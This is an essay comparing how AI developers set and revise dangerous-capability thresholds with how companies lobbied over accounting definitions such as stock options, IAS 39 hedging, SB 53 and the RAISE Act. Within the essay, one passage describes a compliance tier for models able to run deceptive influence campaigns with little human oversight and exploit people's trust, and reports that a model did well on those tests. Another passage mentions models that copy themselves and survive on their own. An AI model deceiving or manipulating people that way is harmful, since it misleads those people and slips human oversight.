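The UK AI Security Institute first reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in three of ten runs, and its later evaluation found six of ten. Chance alone could explain the difference, but the model would have fallen below a 50% threshold in the first evaluation and above it in the second.

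Fixing the number of runs in advance also stops a developer from repeating a test until it gets a result it likes. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten runs. If the developer could run three sets of ten and report only the set with the fewest successes, the chance of reporting no successes would rise to 29%.

The test budget needs the same treatment. In one of Anthropic's biological design tests, each model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, while human participants could spend two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* (2026) estimates that the humans' resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's, and suggests that the model might have done better with more. Anthropic also tried a version with two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and reports from earlier attempts. Both Mythos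 Preview and Opus 4.8 improved, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the larger budget and how much from the reports.

A fixed budget will become too small as computation gets cheaper and attackers can afford more of it. Whoever sets the threshold would have to raise the budget on a schedule and retest older models each time to keep their scores comparable with new ones.

### When the wording is too vague

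Judgment-based thresholds can have the opposite problem, because even the developer that wrote one may be unsure whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company says it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower biological threshold.

The higher threshold, for models that could "significantly help" capable teams make and deploy weapons worse than past catastrophes, had a different problem. Anthropic wrote that, at face value, many models already gave such teams significant help, but that this very literal reading didn't match the risks it was worried about. A literal reading exempted the company in the lease example, but here it covered too many models, and Anthropic set that reading aside.

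Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May to fix this. The test is now whether a model could replace rare specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its earlier arguments for why models fell short still hold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

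The new wording probably describes the danger better, and keeping a threshold that many models already meet would have been pointless. But the timing makes the change harder to trust. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 two days after the new policy took effect. It relied on automated biological tests, without new trials involving people, because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) questions that decision, partly because the threshold had just changed and partly because Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the tests.

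Vague wording for a very severe outcome may also favor a verdict of "not crossed". A developer can support that verdict for the higher biological threshold with just one step where the model seems weak, but showing that the model has crossed it requires evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, which the developer can't ethically test from start to finish. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) points out that vague wording can have this effect even when everyone acts in good faith.

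The verdicts also depend on the judgment of few people. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, according to the review of that model's system card. The reviewers still agreed that the model had probably not crossed the higher threshold. However, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support its February 2026 judgment that the risk from automated research was very low.

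Anthropic says that its threshold for automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize". In July it further clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if automated research only kept AI progress at its usual pace, even if progress would otherwise have slowed by half. The company still has to judge whether automation plausibly caused any doubling in the pace of progress that does occur.

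Safeguards raise the same difficulty. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret its standard for resisting misuse in several ways and that a precise target was hard to identify.

### Using a number to start a review

A number can also determine when a developer must examine a model, while the conclusion is left to judgment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, or six months of improvements made after the main training. Claude Opus 4.1 reached neither line in 2025, so the policy didn't require new evaluations, although Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports some.

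One advantage of a numerical deadline is that missing it is obvious. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. Nobody could measure a breach of a duty to make "a strong argument" that way. But the company also found that the three-month limit led its staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the limit to six months.

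Developers could still split a large improvement into small ones. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment when a model has four times the effective compute of the previous release. Two successive threefold increases would not trigger it, even though together they make a ninefold increase. To prevent this, the rule has to compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

Anthropic also turned an early threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint. Reaching it no longer led automatically to stronger safeguards, only to further evaluation and faster preparation, because the company had decided that the abilities it first described weren't dangerous enough to justify more. A badly set number does less harm when it leads to an unnecessary review than when it stops a release.

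That is true only of thresholds that trigger review too early. If all new models exceed the experts' virology score, a review rule based on that score will send every one of them to the reviewers, which is expensive but safe. But if better algorithms let developers train equally risky models with less compute, a compute threshold will miss those models. The EU's rule partly addresses both errors. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

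*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the broad biological thresholds and adding measurable levels below them. These might depend on how long people take to finish one step with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct it. A developer would commit to the levels in advance, and if its model reached one, it would have to strengthen its safeguards or justify not doing so. The post doesn't suggest numbers, and finding good ones for each step would take many of the expensive trials that developers already struggle to run.

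Jackson and colleagues would combine numbers and judgment in the estimate itself. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative so people can tell when a model is approaching one. Their method, a Bayesian network, links the probabilities of separate events, such as whether AI makes a phishing message more convincing and whether the target then responds. Experts can supply a probability where data is missing and revise it later. Outsiders could then challenge a particular guess, but they might not realize how many guesses went into a precise-looking total.

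Mixed designs work badly if judgment can only overrule the number in the developer's favor. Anthropic's compliance framework has a tier for models that can run deceptive influence campaigns with less than 10% human oversight and can also build relationships and exploit trust. Mythos 5.1 did well in the company's tests, but Anthropic decided it had not "conclusively" reached the tier because nobody had shown that it worked on real people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, argues that the company should treat the model as having reached the tier until it can show otherwise. Anthropic was more cautious about cyberattacks. It judged the same model to be below the next tier but applied that tier's safeguards anyway.

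Someone also has to review these judgements, and under the international lease rule, outside auditors did. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outside groups examine a near-final version for several risks, but it disclosed no such review for biological and chemical weapons, where the verdict depended most on judgement.

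## Lobbying over definitions

A company can redesign a lease or a chip to fall outside a definition, but it may be cheaper to get the definition changed before it takes effect. Companies have often tried this in accounting, and in three cases we know fairly well who wanted what and how they got it.

### Stock options in the United States

An employee stock option is a right to buy the employer's shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. Under a 1972 rule, companies recorded as an expense only the amount by which the share price exceeded that fixed price on the day of the grant. Companies usually set the two prices equal, so the expense was zero. In June 1993 the FASB proposed that companies estimate the options' value and record it as an expense.

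Suppose a start-up grants its staff options to buy a million shares at $20 each, the current market price. Staff must stay two years before using them. Because the share price may rise, a pricing model values each option at $8. Under the old rule, the company records no cost. Under the proposed rule, it records $8 million spread over two years, so a yearly profit that would have been $10 million becomes $6 million.

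Opponents of expensing employee stock options argued that shareholders, not the company, bore the cost, and that nobody could value the options accurately. The FASB replied that options were pay for work, like a salary, and that a cost of zero was plainly wrong. *Stock Options* (Lyke and Shorter, 2005) sets out both positions for Congress.

The FASB had little support for its stock option proposal. According to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*, the six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter of concern, and a memo for a Silicon Valley rally in March 1994 blamed "7 Bureaucrats", the board's seven members. Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill to block the proposal. According to a memo in the SEC Historical Society's *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling* (1993), he conceded that the FASB's approach "may be defensible" as accounting theory but objected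 to its effect on jobs and competitiveness.

In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the FASB to keep its old treatment of employee stock options. The resolution had no legal force, and Dennis Beresford, the FASB's chairman at the time, told CFO magazine that it was "basically a warning shot". He was more worried about Senator Joseph Lieberman's legislation, which he said would have effectively put the board out of business. Senator Carl Levin had pushed the other way in 1991 with a bill to make companies record stock options as an expense, which was part of the reason the FASB took the project up again.

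The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported the FASB but now advised it to back down. The FASB's 1995 standard let companies keep the old method if they showed in a footnote what their profit would have been under the new one, and nearly all kept the old method.

People who were involved still disagree about how serious the threat was. The FASB later wrote that the opposition had "directly threatened" its existence as an independent body, according to Accounting Today's *Dickering Around with Stock Options*. In the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with Arthur Levitt* (2013), Levitt called his advice one of his most significant mistakes and doubted that Congress would have taken over. But he was speaking in hindsight, and the board had to decide while the legislation was pending.

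The FASB won ten years later. After the Enron scandal, investors and some of the big accounting firms changed sides, and by July 2004 more than 750 companies were expensing stock options or had announced that they would. The House of Representatives still voted 312 to 111 to limit the requirement to options held by a company's top five executives. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reported that Richard Shelby, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the bill. This time the SEC also backed the board, and the FASB made expensing compulsory that December. The investment bank Bear Stearns had estimated that expensing options would have cut the 2003 profits of companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 by 44%.

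*Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets* (Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner, 2019) found that once companies had to deduct the cost of stock options from profit, the valuations of those that paid heavily in options fell. Their businesses had not changed, and investors could already have found the cost in the footnotes. A consulting firm's study of 335 companies that recorded the expense voluntarily found no effect on their share prices, but this is weaker evidence because those companies probably had the least to lose. The companies that fought for a footnote in 1994 seem to have been right that it would hurt them less. A worrying test result deep in a long AI safety report may likewise get less attention than a change in the model's official risk level.

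### The European carve-out

The EU's dispute over IAS 39, the international standard on financial instruments, was about what counts as a hedge. Bank customers can withdraw money from their current accounts at any time, but most of it stays for years. Many European banks therefore treat these deposits as long-term, fixed-rate funding and use interest-rate swaps (contracts that exchange fixed payments for variable ones) to offset the risk from changing rates.

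Suppose interest rates rise and a bank's swaps lose €20 million. Its deposits still cost it almost nothing, so they become worth about €20 million more to it. Under IAS 39 the bank had to show the loss on the swaps but not the gain on the deposits, unless it qualified for hedge accounting, which offsets the two. The standard did not allow hedge accounting for deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. Banks complained that their profits would swing for no economic reason.

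On 10 June 2003, the heads of France's eight largest banks gave the European Commission's president, Romano Prodi, a paper asking that IAS 39 not apply to customers' deposits and loans, according to the French Banking Federation's *2003 Management Report* (2003). On 4 July, President Jacques Chirac wrote to Prodi that the two standards on financial instruments could encourage short-sighted management. That month the EU adopted all the international standards except those two.

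The banks' federation had an interest in claiming credit for this, but other evidence supports its account. Agence Europe's *Commission shows it is sensitive to French concerns* (2003) reported at the time that France's concerns had come from banks and insurers, and that Spain and Belgium had raised the problem too. In Accountancy Age's *IFRS update spring 2006* (2006), two partners at the accounting firm Ernst & Young in France said that political pressure had led to the carve-out.

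The EU was about to become the largest user of the international standards, so its power to reject a standard was a serious threat. The IASB offered a compromise in March 2004 but would not concede everything (Armstrong and Jagolinzer 2005, *The IAS 39 "Carve-Out"*). In November the Commission adopted IAS 39 without two sets of provisions.

One of the EU's two carve-outs removed the restriction on hedging deposits. The other removed an option that let companies measure any of their debts at market value. Under that option, a company could record a profit when investors began to doubt that it would pay its debts, because the doubt lowered their market value. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors objected to the option. The IASB narrowed it, and the EU dropped this carve-out in 2005. Outside pressure seems to have improved that part of the standard.

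The Commission called both carve-outs "exceptional and temporary" and expected the IASB to improve the hedging rules by autumn 2005, according to the official questions and answers in Mondo Visione's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2005). The Commission also argued that even the reduced standard was a step forward, because no member state's existing rules covered hedge accounting.

The carve-out was meant to last about a year, but it is still in force more than twenty years later. European banks use it widely, and for many it is the "current practical benchmark", according to the *Draft Comment Letter* (2026) from EFRAG, which advises the Commission on accounting standards. EFRAG writes that the carve-out has significantly influenced its views on a replacement. It welcomes the disclosures that the IASB wants to require, because banks using the carve-out do not have to make them now. The IASB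 published its proposed replacement in December 2025 and gave people until 30 November 2026 to comment (EFRAG's *Risk Mitigation Accounting* (2026)).

### October 2008

During the financial crisis, European governments wanted banks to be able to move assets out of the categories that accountants measure at market value. Suppose the bonds a bank held for trading fell in value from €95 million on 1 July 2008 to €80 million on 30 September. The bank would have to report a €15 million loss for the quarter. If it could reclassify the bonds as loans from 1 July, it would keep them on its books at about €95 million and report no loss, unless there was evidence that the fall was more than temporary.

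The Commission threatened to change the standard if the IASB did not. David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, described this to CFO as "a blunt threat to blow the organization away". According to Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008), he told a British parliamentary committee that he had considered resigning and that another European carve-out would have led the Americans to give up on common standards.

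The IASB changed the standard on 13 October 2008 without its usual consultation. EFRAG recommended the change to the Commission the next day, also without consulting the public (EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* (2008)). Until the start of November, banks could backdate a reclassification to 1 July, so they could see which assets had lost value before choosing which to move. In return, the IASB got a requirement for banks to disclose what they had moved and how this had affected their results. The Commission's version would not have required this disclosure.

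IASB's *Reclassification of Financial Assets* (2008) justified the change partly by pointing out that US GAAP already allowed reclassification in rare circumstances. But the change gave European banks better treatment than American banks, which could not backdate reclassifications and faced stricter rules on writing assets down afterwards. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2012), in *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis*, found that only six of more than 600 American banks used the US option in 2008.

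The study also covered 302 listed banks that used IFRS.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Banks that reclassified assets | More than a third |
| Effect on their combined profits | €22.7 billion higher |
| Average effect on a bank's profit | 44% higher |
| Banks that reclassified but did not fully make the required disclosures | Almost two-thirds |

The last figure is probably the most damaging, because the disclosure requirement was the IASB's main gain from the deal. Investors could undo the change in their own calculations only if a bank made all the required disclosures.

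A later version of the study, *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, estimates that reclassification raised the capital that banks reported to their supervisors by about €19.1 billion, compared with the €107.8 billion that governments injected into the same banks. Share prices fell by about 1% when a bank announced that it had used the option, unless it announced other help at the same time. Banks that reclassified were also weaker in the following years, but they had been in more trouble to begin with, and the researchers do not claim that reclassification caused the later weakness.

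A British parliamentary committee worried that the IASB had been "tarnished by the accusation that it gave in too easily", CFO reported. Refusing might well have been worse, since the European Commission said its own legislation was ready.

### Who turns up to argue about goodwill

Most accounting rules attract much less public attention than the one on stock options did, and the economist Karthik Ramanna argues that this gives companies more influence. In *Political Standards*, he calls such areas of rule-making "thin political markets". Only a few people understand the rule well enough to argue about it, and most of them work for companies that stand to gain or lose. The cost of a bad rule is spread over millions of savers, each of whom loses too little to have a reason to study it. Regulators therefore hear mainly from people who have a private interest in the rule but argue in terms of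 the public good.

Ramanna's best-known evidence concerns mergers. Suppose a company pays $1 billion for a business whose identifiable assets, less its debts, are worth $300 million. The other $700 million is goodwill, a premium for things like the business's reputation and staff. Before 2001, some American companies could use a method called pooling, which added the two companies' books together and recorded no goodwill. The FASB wanted to abolish pooling and make companies write off goodwill over at most 20 years, which in this example would cut profit by at least $35 million a year.

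Technology companies objected strongly to ending pooling, and a Cisco executive told the Senate that it would "stifle technology development". The FASB abolished pooling in 2001 but dropped the yearly charge for goodwill. Companies then had to write goodwill down only when its value fell, and their own managers estimated that value.

Ramanna found that companies in favor of pooling were linked through political donations to members of Congress who pressed the FASB on the issue. Companies also tended to support the new goodwill rule more if it gave them more discretion. He concluded that the rule was at least partly a response to political pressure. The evidence is suggestive, but a politician from a technology district may defend its employers whether or not they donate. Skinner (2008), in *Discussion of The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting*, found the evidence interesting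 and new but questioned the main conclusion.

The FASB expected managers to use their discretion over goodwill impairment to share what they knew about their companies' prospects. Ramanna and Watts (2009), in *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment*, looked at companies whose share prices suggested that their goodwill had lost value. They did not find support for the FASB's prediction, and some of their findings were consistent with managers using the discretion for their own benefit.

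The theory of thin political markets fits the earlier cases fairly well. Anyone can understand that pay is a cost, and once investors began to argue for expensing options, Congress failed to stop it. Few voters have an opinion on hedging current accounts, and that carve-out has lasted more than two decades. Two cases don't prove the theory, but they suggest that a concession on an obscure definition may last longer than one on a well-known definition.

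### What companies know

Companies also take part because they know things that regulators don't. The French banks asked the EU to consult them early so that its rules would be realistic. Their argument about deposits had merit, because banking supervisors already accepted the hedging that IAS 39 would have penalized. A standard setter that ignored the banks would have missed this.

The same is true of AI, probably more so. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, explains that California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and then tries to generate evidence that the government can check. The report itself shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the California office that receives incident reports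 under the law. Many of the people who can judge a definition will therefore at some point work for an organization that the definition affects. These moves are not evidence of improper influence, and the last may even help the California office do its job.

A regulator can use a company's knowledge without accepting its conclusions by asking for evidence that others can check. For example, a bank can show from its records how long deposits stay, and a developer can show that a proposed test gives different results on different days or that a harmless model would fail it. Claims about what a rule would do to a whole industry are much harder to check in advance. Silicon Valley companies warned in 1994 that expensing stock options would destroy Silicon Valley, but this could only be tested after the FASB required expensing in 2004, and Silicon Valley survived the change.

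### From SB 1047 to SB 53

AI laws are much newer than accounting standards, but several of their definitions have already changed between drafts. California's first attempt was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later.

| | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | SB 53, as signed in September 2025 |
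|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties only for developers with large revenues |
| Main harm figures | "Mass casualties", or $500 million in damage | The same | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Central duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or apply a list of safeguards | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of such harm, and do not release a model that poses one | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

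The table leaves out a separate test in the August version for developers who heavily modified someone else's model.

Some changes to the definitions made the law stricter, and others made it looser. Removing "similar performance" narrowed the law, because the phrase would have covered an efficient model that was as capable as a larger one. It also made the law clearer, because a developer can add up its computing costs more easily than it can predict how a model will compare with others. Replacing "mass casualties" with a number made the harm definition clearer too. SB 53's casualty threshold started at 100 people in January 2025 and later fell to 50, which made it stricter, but the bill's dollar figure is twice as high as SB 1047's.

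The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in the developer's central duty. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 requires them to do what their own frameworks promise. A lower harm threshold has less effect when the developer decides how to respond to risks that meet it.

Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is unusually well documented. In July 2024 it wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected to letting the state punish developers before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and it opposed the state agency the bill would have created. In August the legislature dropped the agency and limited the penalties the state could impose before harm occurred. Wiener's office said publicly that it had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's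 proposals. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Wiener presented the $100 million test as reassurance to start-ups that the bill would not cover them. Start-ups and their investors had complained loudly, so he was probably responding to them. It is less clear who came up with the number.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 explain little of what came next. He wrote that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also starts at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its fullest duties for the richest developers. The two bills differ most in what they require of those developers. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed SB 1047, so SB 53 was closer to what they wanted, but this doesn't show that they persuaded him. A group of experts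 Newsom appointed after the veto had also recommended transparency and outside verification, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report.

SB 53 also changed during its passage. A July 2025 version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. In September the legislature removed the audit requirement and added the revenue test. The printed amendments don't show who asked for either change, so attributing either one to a particular company would be guesswork.

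In one public request, in August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with the federal government. SB 53 included only the narrow equivalence clause for federal incident-reporting rules. OpenAI may have helped put equivalence on the agenda, but it did not get most of what it requested.

### New York's RAISE Act

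New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and the amended version follows California's law closely.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
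| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm | Forbidden | Not specifically forbidden |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments to New York's law made its definition of harm stricter but weakened the law in most other respects. A start-up that spends $200 million on training but earns little would have had the full duties under the June version but avoids them under the amended one. The amended act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

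Hochul's stated reason was to build on California's framework and give the two states a common standard. Companies had also asked for consistent rules, and the threats against state AI regulation were public. In November 2025 a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against congressional candidate Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly. In December President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

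All of this happened shortly before Hochul's decision, which suggests it may have influenced her. But she may have preferred California's approach anyway, and the fund's main target was Bores, who had already got his bill through the legislature. Opponents' threats against the sponsor and the states are documented, and so are the final law's weaker requirements for developers, but any causal link between them is still an inference.

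New York's case also shows how convergence can spread a concession from one jurisdiction to another. California had already replaced a ban on unreasonable risks with a duty to publish a framework. New York adopted the same change when it copied California's text to make the two laws consistent, so a company that had argued for it successfully in California did not need to do so again in New York.

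### Which risks the EU's code covers

The EU's code of practice went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before the final version in July. The clearest change to a definition was to the list of systemic risks that every developer must assess.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
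| Automated AI research | Listed as a separate risk | Not a separate compulsory risk | Not a separate compulsory risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | Not on the compulsory list |
| Other systemic risks | Developers should consider them | Mostly optional | Developers must look for them through a set process |

The third draft was narrower than the first, and the final code partly reversed the narrowing. Developers still don't have to assess discrimination in every case, but they must now look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and deal with any they find.

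Both sides lobbied in public. In February 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the draft code's requirements unworkable and said the company would not sign it as it stood. In March several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested that the third draft made it optional for developers to consider important risks. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April that large developers had attended workshops with the drafters that were closed to most other participants.

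Developers had better access through the workshops, but that doesn't prove they used it to get discrimination removed from the list. The drafters may have decided for themselves that discrimination was a poor fit, since other parts of the AI Act cover it and the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. The partial reversal after parliamentarians protested is no stronger as evidence of influence from the other side. Meta refused to sign the final code, so it evidently did not get everything it wanted.

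Developers can influence some definitions without lobbying. They write the thresholds in their own safety frameworks and can change them without persuading a legislature. The companies behind the White House accord have also agreed to develop common standards among themselves.

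## What common accounting rules did to quality and comparability

Companies fought over the rules for stock options, hedging and goodwill because they expected those rules to change what investors saw. When the EU, Australia and others made IFRS compulsory from 2005, thousands of companies switched at almost the same time. Researchers could then study the effect of replacing an entire rulebook by comparing the companies' accounts and the trading in their shares before and after. Most of the evidence suggests that the figures became more alike. Researchers still disagree about whether the figures became better, and about how much of any improvement came from the rules.

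### Smooth profits and late losses

Researchers can't observe accounting quality directly, so they look for signs of it. One sign of poor quality is profit smoothing, in which managers move income from good years to bad ones, as German rules let Daimler-Benz do with its reserves.

Another sign of accounting quality is how quickly a company records a loss. If managers learn in 2006 that a factory will bring in €30 million less than they expected, they can write off the whole €30 million that year, or say nothing and let profits come in €10 million lower in each of the next three years. To measure this, researchers usually look for large losses or check whether profit falls in the same year as the share price.

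Researchers also study accruals, the differences between profit and cash. A company that delivers €5 million of goods in December and gets paid in March has a €5 million accrual at the end of the year. Such accruals are normal, but a company can use them aggressively, for example by assuming that doubtful customers will pay.

Smoothing is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because smoother figures can be more accurate. If a builder does the same amount of work in each of two years and receives €20 million at the end, all the cash arrives in the second year. Ignoring costs, the accounts should show €10 million in each year. The signs also affect each other, because a company that starts recording its losses promptly will have less smooth profits even if it changes nothing else.

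### Voluntary and compulsory adopters

The two best-known studies of quality reached opposite conclusions. Barth, Landsman and Lang (2008), in *International Accounting Standards and Accounting Quality*, studied companies that had mostly adopted the international standards voluntarily. Ahmed, Neel and Wang (2013), in *Does Mandatory Adoption of IFRS Improve Accounting Quality?*, studied companies in countries that switched to them in 2005.

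| | Barth and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting companies | From 21 countries | From 20 countries |
| Comparison group | Similar companies using domestic standards other than US GAAP | Companies in countries that did not adopt IFRS, matched on legal enforcement, industry, size, valuation and performance |
| Manipulation of profit | Less | More smoothing and more aggressive accruals |
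| Recording of losses | Earlier | Later |
| Other results | Accounts more closely related to share prices | No significant difference in how often companies met profit targets |

The difference is most likely due to which companies adopted the standards. A company that chooses international standards may be about to sell shares abroad and need foreign investors to trust it. It might also hire a better auditor and stop smoothing its profits, which would improve its accounts even if the new standards were no better than the old ones. In the 2007 version of their paper, Barth and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure whether the reporting system or changes in incentives and the economy had caused the improvement, though they had designed the study to reduce the effects of both kinds of change.

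A company that has to switch may have no such plans. IFRS also gives managers considerable discretion, which may make it easier for a company to smooth its profits than under a more detailed national rulebook. But Ahmed and colleagues' comparison has a weakness too, because the adopters and the comparison group were in different countries. Anything else that changed in the adopting countries around 2005 could have affected the result. The researchers matched companies on how strong enforcement was, but enforcement could still have changed. They also called their evidence preliminary, and some companies may have needed a few years to learn the new rules.

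Some studies found that accounting quality improved after IFRS became compulsory. Chua, Cheong and Gould (2012) found this in Australia over the first four years after IFRS became compulsory there in January 2005. As examples of the wider literature, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, cite three studies that found better quality after compulsory adoption and four that found no improvement or a decline.

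More studies of the same kind would not necessarily settle the matter. In *EAA PhD Forum 2015 Presentation*, Leuz (2015) told doctoral students that "piling up" research doesn't work when every study has the same problem. Between 2004 and 2008, the EU also introduced new laws on insider trading, company disclosure, share offerings, takeovers and investment services. Researchers can measure smoothing only over several years, and by then all of these laws have affected the company.

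### Whether the accounts became more comparable

Two sets of accounts are comparable if they describe similar events in a similar way. Researchers often test this by estimating how each company's profit usually responds to news, using its share price to measure the news. Suppose a German company usually reports a profit of 4% of its market value in a year when its shares fall by 10%, and a similar Spanish company reports 6%. If this gap of two percentage points narrows to half a point after both adopt IFRS, their accounts have probably become more comparable.

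Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, summarize three studies that found improvements of different kinds.

- Barth and co-authors (2012) compared companies that had to adopt IFRS with American companies. They found that the two groups' figures were comparable, and more so when the IFRS companies were in common-law countries with strong enforcement. (Common-law countries, such as Britain and Australia, have legal systems that rely heavily on court decisions.)
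- Yip and Young (2012) found that companies' accounts responded to economic events more similarly after adoption, and that one company's results revealed more about another's. The improvement was larger between countries whose legal systems had the same origin.
- Wang (2014) looked at share prices. After the switch, the shares of companies that had to adopt IFRS reacted more strongly when a company that had adopted it earlier by choice announced its profits. They did not react more strongly to companies that didn't use IFRS.

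Wang's comparison is useful because European markets were becoming more integrated anyway. If investors had simply started paying more attention to foreign companies, share prices should have reacted more to all of them. A stronger reaction shows that investors treated the figures as more comparable, but it doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

Barth and co-authors' result is harder to interpret because the FASB and the IASB had been aligning their standards since 2002. Some of the similarity between American and foreign companies' accounts may have come from those changes and not from the decision to adopt IFRS. Both this study and Yip and Young's also found that legal systems mattered. The same standards apparently produced more similar accounts where courts and regulators were already similar.

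Accounts can also become more comparable without becoming better. If every company in Europe hid its losses in the same way, their accounts would be easy to compare. So the findings on comparability can be right even if Ahmed and colleagues are also right that quality fell.

### Respected standards in East Asia

Researchers had reasons to doubt the power of standards even before Europe switched. Ball, Robin and Wu (2003), in *Incentives versus standards*, studied Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. All four had based their standards on British, American and international ones, which accountants generally respected more than those of code-law countries such as Germany and Japan, where the government writes the accounting rules. Yet companies in the four economies recorded their losses no faster than companies in code-law countries, which suggests that standards did not determine quality.

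Ball's explanation, according to Chicago Booth's *Accounting Abroad*, is that family networks and personal ties were important in these economies, auditors gained little by being objective, and shareholders were unlikely to sue them for approving misleading accounts. Managers who wanted to delay reporting a loss therefore had little to fear, whatever the standard required.

Ball's second example is from China, where companies with foreign shareholders had to prepare two sets of accounts. Chinese auditors checked one set under Chinese rules, and a big international accounting firm checked the other under international standards. The international set reflected losses no better than the Chinese set. This is a good test in one respect, because both sets came from the same company and managers.

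Holthausen (2003), in *Testing the Relative Power of Accounting Standards Versus Incentives*, agreed that the East Asian evidence was consistent with a large role for incentives, enforcement and ownership. But he saw problems with how the researchers defined quality, both for accounts and for standards. Investors might want more from accounts than quick recording of losses. Standards could also be good in ways the test would not detect, for example by requiring companies to explain their debts.

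Later evidence from the region is mixed. Phetruen (2016) found less profit smoothing in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore after they moved to IFRS, especially among the companies that had smoothed most. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, because companies with extreme figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. In Thailand, he found no strong evidence that moving towards IFRS reduced unexplained accruals. Boards of directors and large shareholders seemed to restrain them, but the biggest audit firms did not.

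### Adopting only the label

Companies in the same country can also apply the same standards very differently. *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) divides companies that adopted international standards into "serious" and "label" adopters. Serious adopters switched as part of a wider effort to be more transparent, while label adopters changed little except the name of the standards in their accounts.

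The researchers could not ask companies which kind they were, so they looked for changes in three signs: a company's reasons to be transparent, its actual reporting, and the outside scrutiny it received. They then looked at liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can trade a company's shares, and the cost of capital, meaning the return investors demand.

| | Liquidity | Cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
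| Voluntary adopters on average | Often no change | Often no change |
| Serious adopters | Rose | Fell |
| Label adopters | No such improvement | No such improvement |

The results were similar when adoption was compulsory, so an investor can't tell much about how open a company is just from its use of IFRS.

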